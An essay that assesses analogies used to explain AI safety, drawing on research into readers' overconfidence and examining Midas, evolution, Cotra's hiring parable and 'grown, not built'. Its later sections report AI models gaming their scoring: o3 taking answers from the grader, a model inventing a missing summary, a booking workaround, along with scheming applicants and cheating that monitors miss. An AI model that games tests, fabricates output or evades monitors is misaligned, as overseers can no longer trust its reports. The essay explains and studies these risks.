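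The last change makes the question easier but removes the reminder that somebody is making a choice. Orangutans inventing humans is strange to imagine, but it corresponds to humans building an AI system more intelligent than themselves. Someone who reads only the rewrite may understand why a more intelligent species can be dangerous without realising that the argument is about whether to create one. A literal sentence would fix this: "Unlike chimpanzees, who had no say in whether humans evolved, people can decide whether to build such a system."

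The new version is easier to read, but nobody has shown that readers learn more from it. Its writer relied on instinct and on conversations with people outside the field, and says the messages have not been rigorously tested. Someone could test the two versions by giving them to different groups of readers and asking both groups who in the story corresponds to AI developers, a question on which the original might do better.

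### The risotto chef

An analogy can be hard to follow even when the reader knows everything in it. Dahlgren uses a chef to explain the difference between a *base optimiser* and a *mesa-optimiser*. An optimiser is a process that searches for whatever does best on some measure. Training is an optimiser because it searches for network settings that score well. Training may sometimes produce a system that also searches, for example by comparing several plans before acting. Researchers call training the base optimiser and the resulting system a mesa-optimiser. They worry that a mesa-optimiser may search for something other than what training rewarded.

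In Dahlgren's version, the base optimiser is a chef who wants to cook a good risotto and learns that seasoning matters a lot. The mesa-optimiser is a process for perfecting the seasoning. Readers can follow this without knowing much about risotto. But the analogy can mislead them, because the chef perfects the seasoning to improve the risotto and can taste it as he goes. Nothing in the kitchen has aims that could differ from his. A newcomer may therefore think that a mesa-optimiser is a helpful step in a larger plan, even though the term exists because a mesa-optimiser might not help.

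Dahlgren assumes that readers have already seen the terms, and leaves out exact definitions to concentrate on intuitions. For those readers, the chef may be a useful reminder. But a newcomer could not tell which facts about the chef matter until she knew what a mesa-optimiser is, which is what the analogy is meant to explain.

For a reader who knows what training is, a literal explanation can be just as short:

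Training (the base optimiser) searches for settings that score well. It can produce a system that does its own searching (a mesa-optimiser), such as a program that compares possible moves before choosing one. That system may search for something other than what training rewarded.

This version takes 44 words, compared with 47 for the chef analogy, and it includes the worry. If the writer still wants an analogy, a company that promotes whoever sells the most would be a better one. The company selects people by their results, and the person it promotes makes her own plans, which may be aimed at advancing her career. The writer would need to mention that she had aims before the company hired her, whereas a system gets whatever aims it has from training.

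### When an unfamiliar source is worth teaching

The best reason to use an unfamiliar source is that readers have few preconceptions about it. Dahlgren explains goal misgeneralisation with a pianist who practises Bach to please her pianist friends, then finds that people at ordinary parties only want to hear "Let It Be". Most readers will follow this at once, but they also know that a pianist can see that her audience is bored and play something else, so they may expect an AI system to notice its mistake in the same way. Few readers have expectations about birds that follow lamps. The writer can also give an invented source exactly the relation that matters, as with the lamps, which follow the safe paths in the valley but not in the passes. Even so, a king and a row of cliffs give the analogy some of the mood of a fairy tale.

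There is little direct evidence for the advantage of a familiar analogy. Halpern and colleagues reported in 1990 that, for all three topics they tested, readers remembered more when an analogy came from a distant subject than when it came from a closely related one. But a distant subject can still be familiar. For example, plumbing is very different from blood circulation, but most people know something about pipes.

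A long text can also repay the cost of teaching a source. If the source takes *T* words to teach, and each later point is *d* words shorter because of it, the analogy saves space once the number of points *n* is large enough that

*n* × *d* > *T*

If a source took 188 words to teach, the average length of the analogies in Wiley and colleagues' texts, and saved 50 words on each point, it would have saved more words than it took by the fourth point. A book can easily return to a source that often, but a newspaper article probably can't. The formula leaves out what the reader forgets between chapters. The savings also have to come from reusing the same relation, not from adding new correspondences.

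When an analogy draws on something real, the subject can be worth learning about in its own right. A reader who has to learn how inspectors monitor nuclear sites to follow a comparison with AI at least learns something true about nuclear inspection. The parable about the birds teaches her the rules of a made-up story, so it is useful only for what it explains about AI.

### When to leave the analogy out

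A writer who isn't sure about an analogy can write the explanation with and without it and compare the lengths. The version with the analogy has to include everything the reader needs to know about the source, the main correspondences and the most misleading difference. If the literal version is the same length or shorter, the writer should normally use it. For example, comparing a human reviewer to the third umpire in cricket fails this test, because "A human reviewer checks only those decisions that an AI system passes on to her" is a complete explanation without the umpire.

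Even fairly abstract claims can be explained briefly without an analogy. The writer who replaced the orangutan also explained in about 100 words why AI systems can behave unexpectedly. People have mostly developed technology by understanding how it works. With AI, a computer learns to produce the right outputs without anyone telling it how, so people often don't know why it does what it does. It may therefore do things nobody expected or wanted, and if it is powerful, the consequences could be catastrophic.

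Donnelly and McDaniel found a trade-off between details and inferences, so a definition rarely needs an analogy. When readers will have to apply an idea to new situations, a longer explanation with an analogy may be worth the space if they know the source. If they don't, the writer can instead ask them why a stated fact is true, a method from McDaniel and Donnelly that doesn't require a source.

A writer can also replace an unfamiliar analogy with an example of the target itself. Suppose a program learns a game where it has to reach a coin, and in every practice level the coin is at the far right. The program may learn to run to the right. If it does, it will still run to the right, past the coin, when the coin is somewhere else. This example explains goal misgeneralisation as vividly as the birds do, and the reader doesn't have to work out what the lamps and keepers stand for.

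## How a familiar analogy can create false confidence

A reader has less reason to doubt herself when an explanation uses a blanket or a balloon as an analogy than when it uses a third umpire. She recognises the familiar object at once, reads the sentence easily, and may take that ease as a sign that she has understood the topic. But she may know less about the object than she thinks, or know it well and still learn little about the topic from the analogy.

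### The illusion of explanatory depth

Most people think they know how a zip works until somebody asks them to explain it. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later article, describes how they measured it. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, including zips and can openers, then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of them. When they rated those four again, their ratings fell. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of national capitals, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

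Griffin, Hildenbrand and Wiley (2025), in *Do Analogies in Geoscience Textbooks Inflate Judgments of Understanding?*, point out that people were more overconfident about familiar devices with visible parts. Writers look for the same properties when they choose the source of an analogy.

One explanation for the illusion is that people confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works. He probably wants to connect his phone to it, not learn about short-range radio waves. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, who questioned Rozenblit and Keil's conclusions, found that people estimated their understanding more accurately when told to think about physical processes instead of uses. Part of the illusion may therefore come from how people interpret the question. That doesn't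 help a writer much, because an analogy rarely makes clear which kind of knowledge readers need. To understand a comparison between the eye and a camera, for example, readers need to know how a lens forms an image, but many only know how to take a photograph.

Even a reader who understands the source may not understand the target. One of the texts in Wiley and colleagues' *When Analogies Harm* compares wind over the Pacific to air escaping from a balloon, which almost anyone can picture. Readers are then tested on where a bulge of warm water will form. It forms in areas of low air pressure, because the wind blows towards low pressure and drags warm surface water with it. The balloon shows which way air moves, and a sheet of paper held in front of it shows that moving air pushes things. The reader still has to combine these two facts and apply them to the ocean, and picturing the balloon clearly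 doesn't show that she has.

### Overconfidence and relative accuracy

To study this, researchers ask readers for a *judgement of understanding*, an estimate of how well they have understood a text. A reader might predict how many of five test questions she will answer correctly. Researchers can compare her estimates with her scores in two ways.

*Overconfidence* is the predicted score minus the actual score, averaged over the texts. *Relative accuracy* is how well she can tell which texts she understood better. Researchers usually measure it as the correlation between her predictions and her scores. The correlation is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if they move in perfectly opposite directions.

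Suppose two readers, Ana and Ben, each read four texts and take a five-question test on each one:

| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Text 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's predictions | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Ana's scores | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Ben's predictions | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Ben's scores | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2.5 |

Ana's overconfidence and relative accuracy are both 1. She overestimates how well she understood every text, but she knows that text 4 is the one to reread. Ben's overconfidence is 0, so he looks realistic on average. But his relative accuracy is −1, so he will probably reread text 4, which he understood best, and skip text 1.

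If analogies make every text seem a little clearer than it is, readers become overconfident. If they do this for only some texts, readers may get worse at telling what they have understood, even though their average prediction of their own understanding stays the same.

### Which readers were misled

Wiley and Jaeger (2015), in *Reading an Analogy Can Cause the Illusion of Comprehension*, studied sixth-grade pupils (aged about 11 or 12) who were learning about the causes of climate change. They concluded that graphs and analogies can make pupils worse at judging their own comprehension. According to Griffin and colleagues, the analogies didn't generally raise pupils' judgements of their comprehension, despite what the title suggests. The overconfidence came mostly from worse understanding, so pupils who read an analogy could feel about as sure as the others while knowing less.

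Wiley and colleagues then looked at what readers base their judgements on. In the first of three experiments, students read five texts with or without analogies and predicted their test score after each one. After the tests, they wrote down how they had made their predictions. Some had relied on superficial cues, such as how interesting or familiar the text seemed or how much of it they could remember. Others had considered whether they could explain the process or connect the ideas. Most students relied on superficial cues, both in this experiment (50 of 83) and in the second (63 of 98), which used six texts and the revised analogies.

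The table gives the average relative accuracy of each group.

| What readers judged by | Experiment 1, no analogies | Experiment 1, analogies | Experiment 2, no analogies | Experiment 2, analogies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superficial cues | 0.20 | −0.13 | 0.19 | −0.12 |
| Whether they could explain or connect the ideas | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.35 |

Students who read analogies and relied on superficial cues to judge their understanding tended to do slightly worse on the topics they thought they had understood best. In both experiments, they judged their understanding significantly less accurately than students who read the same analogies but judged by whether they could explain the process. A more direct test of whether the analogies did harm compares students who relied on superficial cues with and without analogies, and that difference was significant only in the second experiment.

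Yet the revised analogies improved comprehension, with average scores of about 2.6 out of five compared with 2.2. Readers can therefore learn more from a text even when it leaves many of them worse at judging which parts they have learned.

The analogies didn't raise students' average predictions in either experiment, so they didn't make students more confident overall. Wiley and colleagues think the effect varies with the reader and the analogy, because someone may find one source familiar and another dull. They also suggest that some students were judging how well they understood the source. For example, a student who knows how heat gets trapped in a parked car might assume she understands global warming.

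### One-line analogies in geology textbooks

The analogies in those experiments were long, and the texts spelled out the mapping. Textbooks usually give less help. Griffin and colleagues cite an analysis of introductory geoscience materials that found 874 analogies, 81% of them without a mapping. A typical one describes magma as rising through solid rock "like oil rises above vinegar in salad dressing".

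Even an analogy within a single sentence can raise how much readers expect to understand. In *Analogies in Geology Textbooks May Create Illusions of Understanding*, Griffin, Jaeger and colleagues (2024) gave 76 students 28 sentences about geology, either with the textbook's analogy or without it. On a five-point scale, students rated their familiarity with the geology concepts at an average of 2.90 with analogies and 2.03 without. They also rated how much they would understand from a short text about each concept, averaging 3.24 with analogies and 2.62 without. With analogies, students who were more familiar with the things the concepts were compared to expected to understand more (a correlation of 0.53). Most students gave the lowest possible familiarity rating to two of these things, adding ballast to a submarine and using a giant rasp.

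The first experiment in the 2025 paper had a similar result. Sixty-one students rated 37 short statements, and their average expected understanding was 3.45 with analogies and 2.96 without. No statement had a lower average rating with its analogy, even though the analogies made the statements about nine words longer and harder to read, and students generally gave harder-to-read statements lower ratings.

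These results don't show that the analogies gave students false confidence, because the students were predicting how well they would understand a text they hadn't read, and nobody tested them on it afterwards. In the second experiment, 54 students read six textbook excerpts of about 1,000 words, with or without the same analogies, and then took tests. The analogies raised neither their predictions nor their scores. Students overestimated their scores by 1.19 questions out of five whether or not they had read analogies, so most of their overconfidence must have had some other cause.

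Weathering was an exception. Students who read the analogies overestimated their scores by 1.07 questions, compared with 0.23 for the other students, mostly because they did worse on the test. Since this was only one of six topics, it may be a chance result.

Later reports from this line of research disagree about how simple analogies affect readers of long texts. A poster by Wiley, Griffin and colleagues, *Effects of instructional analogies on illusions of understanding in Introductory Geoscience*, reports that simple analogies in excerpts of about 1,000 words raised readers' judgements of their understanding without improving it. A conference abstract from April 2026, *Understanding the Effects of Simple Analogies on Comprehension and Metacomprehension in Geoscience*, reports that they harmed both students' comprehension and the accuracy of their judgements. Both reports are brief summaries,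 so it remains unclear whether one-line analogies inflate confidence in a long text. But neither report nor the 2025 experiment found that such analogies improved understanding.

Griffin and colleagues suggest that bare analogies may be more of a problem for students who skim a textbook for the key sentences. Many people read about AI in a similar way. Someone who sees a social media post comparing AI training to raising a child is more like the students who rated single sentences than those who read 1,000 words.

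### What reduced the problem

One remedy is to elaborate the analogy. A geology textbook says that continental glaciers spread out like honey poured onto a plate, but doesn't explain the comparison. The elaborated version in Wiley and colleagues' poster explains that honey is too weak to support itself in a tall column, so it flows outwards and forms a wide, thin layer. This gives readers a cause to look for in the glacier. According to the poster, elaborating the analogies and adding images improved both students' understanding and their ability to monitor it, though this doesn't show how much the images contributed.

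Another remedy is to ask readers to judge their understanding by whether they can explain the mechanism. In the third experiment in *When Analogies Harm*, Wiley and colleagues randomly assigned 100 students to two groups. They asked one group to think about whether they could answer questions about how or why a process happens, or explain it to a friend. They asked the other to consider how interesting, easy, familiar or memorable the text was. Relative accuracy was 0.34 in the first group and 0.06 in the second.

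Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than the first two experiments, in which students who judged by explanation may have differed from the rest in other ways. But the difference wasn't significant on two alternative measures of relative accuracy. Everyone read analogies, so the instructions might have worked just as well without them.

*Improving Metacomprehension Accuracy in an Undergraduate Course Context* (Wiley, Griffin and colleagues, 2016) tested a similar approach in a research methods course. Students were encouraged to explain the material to themselves and to expect questions that tested comprehension. They had better relative accuracy than a comparison group, and their learning outcomes also differed. The experiment wasn't about analogies, but it suggests that the method is useful outside the laboratory.

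The timing of a reader's explanation probably matters. Rozenblit and Keil's participants rated their understanding of a device lower after trying to explain it, but their ratings rose again after they read an expert's explanation. Griffin and colleagues doubt that this rise reflected real understanding, since their own students overestimated how well they understood the explanations they had read. A reader who struggles to explain something before reading a text may be just as overconfident afterwards, so it is safer to ask her to explain it again at the end.

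Warning readers that a topic is complex may do little to prevent false confidence. In *Confidence and knowledge calibrations after reading an introductory text* (2025), such warnings had no effect on readers' confidence, but a test before reading, with feedback on what they knew, helped them match their confidence to their knowledge. Readers also became more confident after reading, but the increase matched what they had learned, so not all confidence is false.

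### Why "that made sense" is weak evidence

A writer who shows a draft to a friend usually asks whether it made sense. The friend may honestly say yes because the analogy was familiar and the text was easy to read, but those same cues misled readers in Wiley and colleagues' experiments.

A reader's report that an explanation made sense is weak evidence that they understood it, because readers who haven't understood may say the same. Suppose half of all readers understand an explanation. Nine in ten of those who understand it say that it made sense, and so do seven in ten of those who don't. Hearing that it made sense then raises the probability that a reader has understood from 50% to only about 56%, since 0.9/(0.9 + 0.7) ≈ 0.56.

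People may also find an analogy helpful when it serves one purpose but not another. *The promise and limitations of using analogies to improve decision-relevant understanding* reports two online studies with American participants that tested analogies between climate change and medical decisions, disaster preparedness or courtroom trials. People found the medical analogy helpful, and it led them to recognise several features of climate change that matter for decisions. But the analogies didn't improve their knowledge of basic facts about the climate. A writer who had only asked whether the analogy was helpful wouldn't have learned that this knowledge hadn't improved.

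None of these experiments was about AI. Most of the evidence on analogies and confidence comes from American students reading science texts of about 1,000 words or fewer, often for course credit. People who read about AI by choice may pay closer attention, or they may have strong opinions that make them overconfident. Meinsma and colleagues' experiment also showed that explanations don't always raise confidence.

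Still, people other than students also overestimate what they know. In an international survey reported in *Explaining public understanding of the concepts of climate change*, over 70% of participants said they could explain climate change, but only about 41% identified the accepted account from three options. The survey didn't test analogies, and picking an answer from a list is different from explaining something.

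A writer can learn more by asking readers to use an explanation than by asking whether it made sense. Suppose she has compared reward hacking to a pupil who repeats phrases that have earned marks. She can ask the reader to explain, without mentioning pupils or exams, how an AI system might come to rewrite a program's tests instead of fixing the program. A good answer would be that training strengthens whatever behavior raises the score, whether or not the program works. If the reader can only talk about pupils and marks, the writer needs to explain the AI system more clearly.

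## Four common AI safety analogies examined

The best-known analogies in AI safety come from essays, talks and popular books, not from teaching experiments. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, uses King Midas to explain the danger of a badly chosen objective. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), use human evolution to explain how training can produce aims that nobody intended. The researcher Ajeya Cotra compares people who test powerful AI systems to a child who must hire adults to run her company. Many writers say that AI systems are "grown, not built". Writers argue about how well these analogies fit AI, not about what readers took from them, so when they call one helpful or misleading, they are giving a judgement rather than a measured result.

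### King Midas and the genie

In the story of Midas, the king stands for the people who set an AI system's objective, his wish stands for the objective, and the god who grants the wish stands for the system. The food and family that turn to gold stand for whatever the objective leaves out. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, groups the story with the genie in the lamp and the sorcerer's apprentice, and gives the moral of all three as "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

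In the same passage, he states the point mathematically. If a system optimises a function of *n* variables, but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. For example, suppose a workshop has 100 hours a week to divide between production (*x*) and maintenance (*y*), so *x* + *y* = 100. The owner wants the workshop to produce a lot and keep running, which we can represent as *x* × *y*, but she tells a scheduling program to maximise *x*. The program sets *x* to 100 and *y* to 0, so *x* × *y* = 0, while an even split would have given 2,500. It cuts maintenance only because every hour of maintenance is an hour without production. If maintenance took no time, cutting it would not increase production.

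Russell also uses the story to explain a remedy. Conn (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem*, quotes him describing a robot that would have asked Midas whether he meant his food and relatives too. This robot treats a request as evidence of what someone wants, not as the final word. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, adds that a robot in doubt about what people want has a reason to let them switch it off. For example, it may think that a plan is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6 to its owner. Going ahead is worth 2 on average. If it asks first and she stops the bad plan, the average is 5, because she gets 10 half the time and 0 otherwise. In general, if *u* is the plan's value to her,

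E[max(*u*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*u*], 0)

so asking never does worse on average, provided that she judges the plan correctly and asking costs nothing. A robot that is certain its plan is good gains nothing by asking.

The story is one of the best ways to explain Russell's point about left-out variables, because most readers know it and it takes one sentence to tell. But it can easily make them think that an AI system takes words literally because it doesn't understand what people mean. According to the notes for an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Russell, AI "lacks common sense" and simply does whatever people have asked. Other stories of this kind give the same impression. In an essay by Yudkowsky, someone who wants his mother rescued from a building wishes for her to be further from its centre, and a genie could grant that by throwing her out. In a 2017 talk, Soares used Mickey Mouse's enchanted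 broom, which keeps filling a cauldron until the room floods, and called it "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go.

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that language models have weakened the argument based on these stories. GPT-4 generally did what people intended rather than what they literally said, and gave reasonable answers about which outcomes were good. Barnett concluded that one part of the problem, specifying what people value in a form that a machine can use, was turning out easier than MIRI had expected. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values. Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligent system to have trouble predicting what people want. Wishes contain a lot of hidden detail, and he thinks the hard part is getting that detail into the system's preferences rather than its knowledge.

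Commenters then offered their own analogies. One compared asking GPT-4 what is good to phoning a random stranger, which is easy to arrange but solves nothing. Another answered that a language model inside an AI system would be more like a person plugged into your brain, who already knows what you are thinking about.

Later tests suggest that Barnett was right about understanding and Yudkowsky was right that it isn't enough. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025). o3 wrote one that returned the correct answer by taking it from the scoring system's own calculations, and that prevented the system from measuring the real running time. METR then asked o3 ten times whether its plan matched the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, however, o3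 reliably defended its exploits as what the user wanted. METR contrasts o3 with an older system that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. That system had no idea what the objects in the game represented, so it couldn't have known that it was exploiting the score.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes a simpler case. Models were given a set of tasks, one of which was to summarise an article, but the file for that task was empty. The instructions mentioned that a program would check only whether every task had an answer in the right format. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed that the article was missing, read the checking program, and made up a summary. A literal-minded machine would have got stuck on the empty file. In most of the paper's eight settings, every leading model tested exploited the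 scoring at least some of the time. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) likewise found that nearly every newer coding model tested tried to find the answers to hard problems instead of working them out.

In Ovid's version of the myth, the god regrets that Midas has chosen so badly but grants the wish anyway. This is the detail that fits current systems best, and readers who remember only the golden food miss it.

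The Midas analogy can also mislead readers into thinking that he only needed to word his wish more carefully. When METR told o3 not to cheat on one task, or to solve it in the intended way, the model still planned to cheat in most runs. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that telling models not to exploit particular features of a task, or giving them a way to drop out, substantially reduced cheating but didn't end it. METR's result is for one model on one task, so it may be unusually discouraging, but neither result suggests that careful wording is enough.

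Midas also has only his own wishes to satisfy, whereas an AI system often serves several people at once. dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025) recounts a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 handled airline bookings. The airline didn't allow changes to its cheapest tickets, so the model was expected to refuse, but it found that it could upgrade the cabin first and then change the flights. The test counted this as a failure. Anthropic, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.5*, called it creative problem-solving, while admitting that such a workaround could count as reward hacking in other contexts. The passenger got what she wanted but the airline perhaps did not, and the Midas story leaves out this kind of conflict.

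A writer can make Russell's point literally, without suggesting that the machine misunderstands: "An AI system trained to raise a score may sacrifice anything the score leaves out, even if it can tell that nobody wants that."

### Human evolution

Midas gets what he asked for, but AI developers may not, because training may produce a system whose aims differ from the objective they wrote down. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) explain this with human evolution, the central analogy of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

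Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but it gave them desires for food, company and sex rather than an overriding desire for descendants. Those desires led to descendants in the conditions our ancestors lived in. Today people use contraception, and learning why evolution made sex pleasant doesn't stop them. In a 2017 research agenda that Barnett quotes, MIRI used this point to argue that a system could work out what its makers intended and still have no motive to do it.

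Evolution gives newcomers a counterexample from their own experience to an assumption many of them hold, that a system rewarded for being helpful will come to want to help. It also has an advantage over a fable because it really happened. Huntington (2026), a physician who reviewed the book for a family medicine journal, notes that it explains AI through storytelling, analogies and historical examples. But one reader's review doesn't show how many others understood the argument.

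The evolution analogy also suggests several things about AI that may be false. Animals compete for food and mates, so readers may picture AI systems with an inborn instinct to survive. Russell does argue that a capable system would try to stay switched on, but AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk* quotes him as saying it would do so "to succeed in its assigned task", not for its own sake. Readers may also think that evolution wanted descendants and failed to get them. MIRI's agenda warns against this, because natural selection has no intentions. Developers do have intentions. They can test a system halfway through training and change the scoring rule, and in that respect they are more like dog breeders than natural selection.

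The most detailed criticism is of the "sharp left turn", a further claim some writers base on evolution, that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead of safety methods. They reason that evolution took a very long time to produce the human brain, but human abilities then grew enormously within a few thousand years, far faster than genes could change. Training may likewise produce something inside an AI system that gains abilities much faster than training itself could add them.

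Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replies that the human leap had a cause that AI training lacks. When an animal dies, nearly everything it learned is lost, and only a slight change in the species' genes remains. Humans escaped this bottleneck when they began to pass on large amounts of knowledge through culture. *Gradient descent*, the algorithm that adjusts a network's values during training, never had the bottleneck, because each step changes the network directly and starts from the result of the last. AI therefore can't leap ahead as humans did, by starting to keep learning that was previously lost. Pope slightly overstates the contrast, since young chimpanzees also learn to use tools by watching older ones, but chimpanzees have accumulated very little knowledge this way.

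Pope's objection is about abilities, but the difference he describes also matters for goals. Genes can't set each connection in a brain. They build a brain that learns during life, guided by signals such as pleasure and pain. Gradient descent adjusts a neural network's connections directly, as learning does in a living brain. This allows a second mapping, in which training corresponds to a person's lifetime of learning, and the engineers' design work corresponds to evolution.

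| AI | If training is like evolution | If training is like a lifetime of learning |
|---|---|---|
| gradient descent | natural selection | learning from experience |
| the score | surviving descendants | pleasure, pain and other signals |
| the trained system | a human being | an adult with settled habits and values |
| engineers' choice of network and scoring rule | nothing | natural selection |
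| a goal that differs from the score | wanting sex without children | refusing a drug that would feel wonderful |

Both mappings include a goal that differs from the score, so both illustrate the basic point, but they leave readers with different expectations. In the evolution column, the result looks alien to the process that made it, while in the other, most people grow up with values their parents would recognise. A writer who gives only the evolution mapping has chosen the more alarming one, perhaps without meaning to.

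Pope even rejects evolution as an "illustrative example" of how a sharp left turn might happen. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* calls this a leap. If we could never learn from a past case once we knew its mechanism and that mechanism didn't apply directly to AI, we would have to give up most arguments from comparable cases. Pope seems right about the speed of AI progress, because the explanation there depends on the mechanism that differs between evolution and AI. But one real example is enough to illustrate the more modest claim that selecting for a result doesn't make a creature want that result.

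A different objection is that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so natural selection could hardly have made them pursue it. Language models, by contrast, first learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, points out that they therefore need to grasp concepts such as helpfulness and honesty very early. Later training could then attach a system's motives to concepts it already has. Carlsmith accepts that a system can know what honesty means without being motivated by it. His point makes the outcome Yudkowsky and Soares predict less certain, but doesn't rule it out.

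Evidence from current systems is suggestive at best. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after training that rewarded them for reasoning their way to correct answers, mainly in mathematics and programming. After this training, the models exploited flawed scoring between 32% and 170% more often. The average rise was 301% on programming tasks and 43% on other tasks. Training had strengthened a tendency that nobody asked for, and it appeared even in settings unlike the training. METR notes that o3 receives no reward for its score on METR's tests, and interprets its cheating as a habit from training, where a high score did earn a reward. Such a habit resembles the human taste for sugar, which outlasted the scarcity that made it useful. An important difference is that people don't generally sacrifice everything else to have descendants, whereas o3 behaved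 as if it were pursuing the score itself. Researchers don't yet know whether such behaviour reflects anything as settled as a goal.

A literal version might read, "Training keeps whatever scored well, but a system can score well for reasons that make it behave differently when conditions change."

### The child who inherits a company

If training can leave a system with the wrong aims, people need to notice, which is harder when the system is more capable than they are. *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (Cotra, 2021) explains this difficulty with a hiring analogy. An eight-year-old has inherited a trillion-dollar company and has no trusted adult to guide her. She must hire someone to run the company, manage her fortune and look after her as a parent would. In the version on the page for a podcast interview with Cotra, *Accidentally teaching AI models to deceive us*,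 she can't see CVs or check references and has to rely on an interview or work trial she invents herself.

Because the child is so rich, all sorts of people apply. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* describes Cotra's three types of applicant. Saints want to help the child. Sycophants want to please her in the short run, even when this harms her later. Schemers want her wealth and power for themselves.

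| The child's situation | AI |
|---|---|
| eight-year-old | people who train and test AI systems |
| company and fortune | decisions and resources that people might hand over |
| applicants | the different systems that training could produce |
| interview and work trial | training and testing |
| hiring someone | putting a system to work |

All three types have good reason to do well in the interview, which is the relation that matters. Suppose the child thinks an applicant is equally likely to be any of the three, and her interview is one that 95% of saints pass, along with 90% of sycophants and 90% of schemers. When someone passes, the probability that he is a saint rises only from 33% to

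0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.90) ≈ 35%

The eight-year-old needs an interview that saints pass and the others fail, and she may be unable to design one. Making the interview harder doesn't help if it is equally hard for everyone. She could ask each applicant for a business plan, for example, but she can't tell a sound plan from one that will ruin her in ten years.

Cotra's story also has an advantage over most stories about dangerous machines, because it shows readers that deception is not the only risk. The sycophant may not want to rob anyone but still leaves the child worse off.

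But the applicants arrive with motives already formed, and an AI system does not. Training searches through possible systems by repeatedly adjusting one network, so it shapes motives as well as selecting among them. Readers who miss this may wonder where the schemers come from, or think that developers only need to screen them out. Readers may also assume that each system fits only one type, though the same system could be helpful in one situation and flattering in another.

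The child is also more helpless than real testers. She can't interview the same man a thousand times with his memory wiped, read notes of his private reasoning, or have a copy of him check his work, but testers can do something like each of these with a model. METR, for example, prompted a model to look for cheating in o3's written reasoning, and METR staff confirmed the results by reading the reasoning it flagged.

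Still, their tools miss things. METR looked for cheating in a set of runs by another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both by inspecting unusually high scores by hand and by having an AI model read through the runs. Both methods caught the same two cases. The AI reader also caught two that the check on high scores missed, and that check caught one that the AI reader missed. METR found that spotting an exploit sometimes takes careful reading by someone who knows the task, and it expects exploits to become harder to spot as models improve.

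METR also warns that developers who penalise a system whenever a monitor detects cheating may train it to cheat in ways the monitor doesn't notice. Cotra's story helps to explain why. If the child sends home every applicant she catches lying, the liars who remain are the ones she couldn't catch. METR cites some experimental evidence for the warning, and would prefer developers to fix the flaw in the scoring rather than penalise the cheating.

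Sycophancy is the easiest of the three types to observe today. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which covers the model's abilities and safety tests, Anthropic reports that the model was markedly less sycophantic than its predecessor but slightly more likely to be discouraging or dismissive. It was also significantly more likely to state that it was being tested. In this respect, the model is a little like an applicant who remarks that he must be in an interview. The remark doesn't make him a schemer, but the child can learn less from his good behaviour about how he will act afterwards.

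The child in Cotra's analogy doesn't yet represent the people who test today's models, because much of the misbehaviour they have found is easy to see. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* is quite positive about the alignment of current models but expresses great concern about the future. It argues that alignment would be at the easy end of the difficulty scale if developers only had to train away problems they can easily detect. Cotra's analogy explains the harder case, in which people can no longer judge the models' work.

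Cotra's story of an orphan surrounded by fortune hunters also arouses sympathy and suspicion. A less emotive version could use a small firm that hires a specialist whose work nobody there can check. Most adults have been in that position with a mechanic or an accountant, but they can usually ask for a second opinion, an option the orphan doesn't have.

The literal claim is that if we can't judge an AI system's work ourselves, we can't tell from good results on our tests whether it will behave well when it matters.

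### "Grown, not built"

The child can't see into the applicants' minds, and developers have a similar difficulty with systems they made themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares call the second chapter of their book "Grown, Not Crafted". In their online *Resources for Chapter 2*, they explain that AI systems run as code but differ from traditional handcrafted software, and so violate many of the assumptions people make about inventions.

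The gardening analogy compares engineers to gardeners, data and computing power to soil and water, the automatic adjustment of the network to growth, and the finished system to the plant. A gardener chooses the conditions but doesn't put each leaf in place. Similarly, when a chatbot gives a strange answer, there is usually no faulty line of code for an engineer to find and fix, because the behaviour came from training. The analogy corrects the common belief that AI can be fixed like ordinary software.

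Readers may take much more than this from the word "grown". In *AI Is Grown, Not Built*, Twyman compares AI to the crops in his uncle's backyard, whose growth he remembers as "a mystery, a magical black box". He moves very quickly from the idea that nobody wrote the AI's behaviour line by line to the conclusion that no one, not even the experts, understands how generative AI works. He is only one writer, so we can't tell how common his reading is.

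The commenters under Barnett's article argued about the same step. One insisted that AI systems are "white boxes", because developers can read and change every number inside them. Another answered that developers can have access to the numbers without understanding how they produce an answer. Both statements are true, but the gardening analogy conveys only the second. A gardener can't make an exact copy of a tomato plant overnight, or alter any cell she likes to see what happens, but AI researchers can do the equivalent with an AI system.

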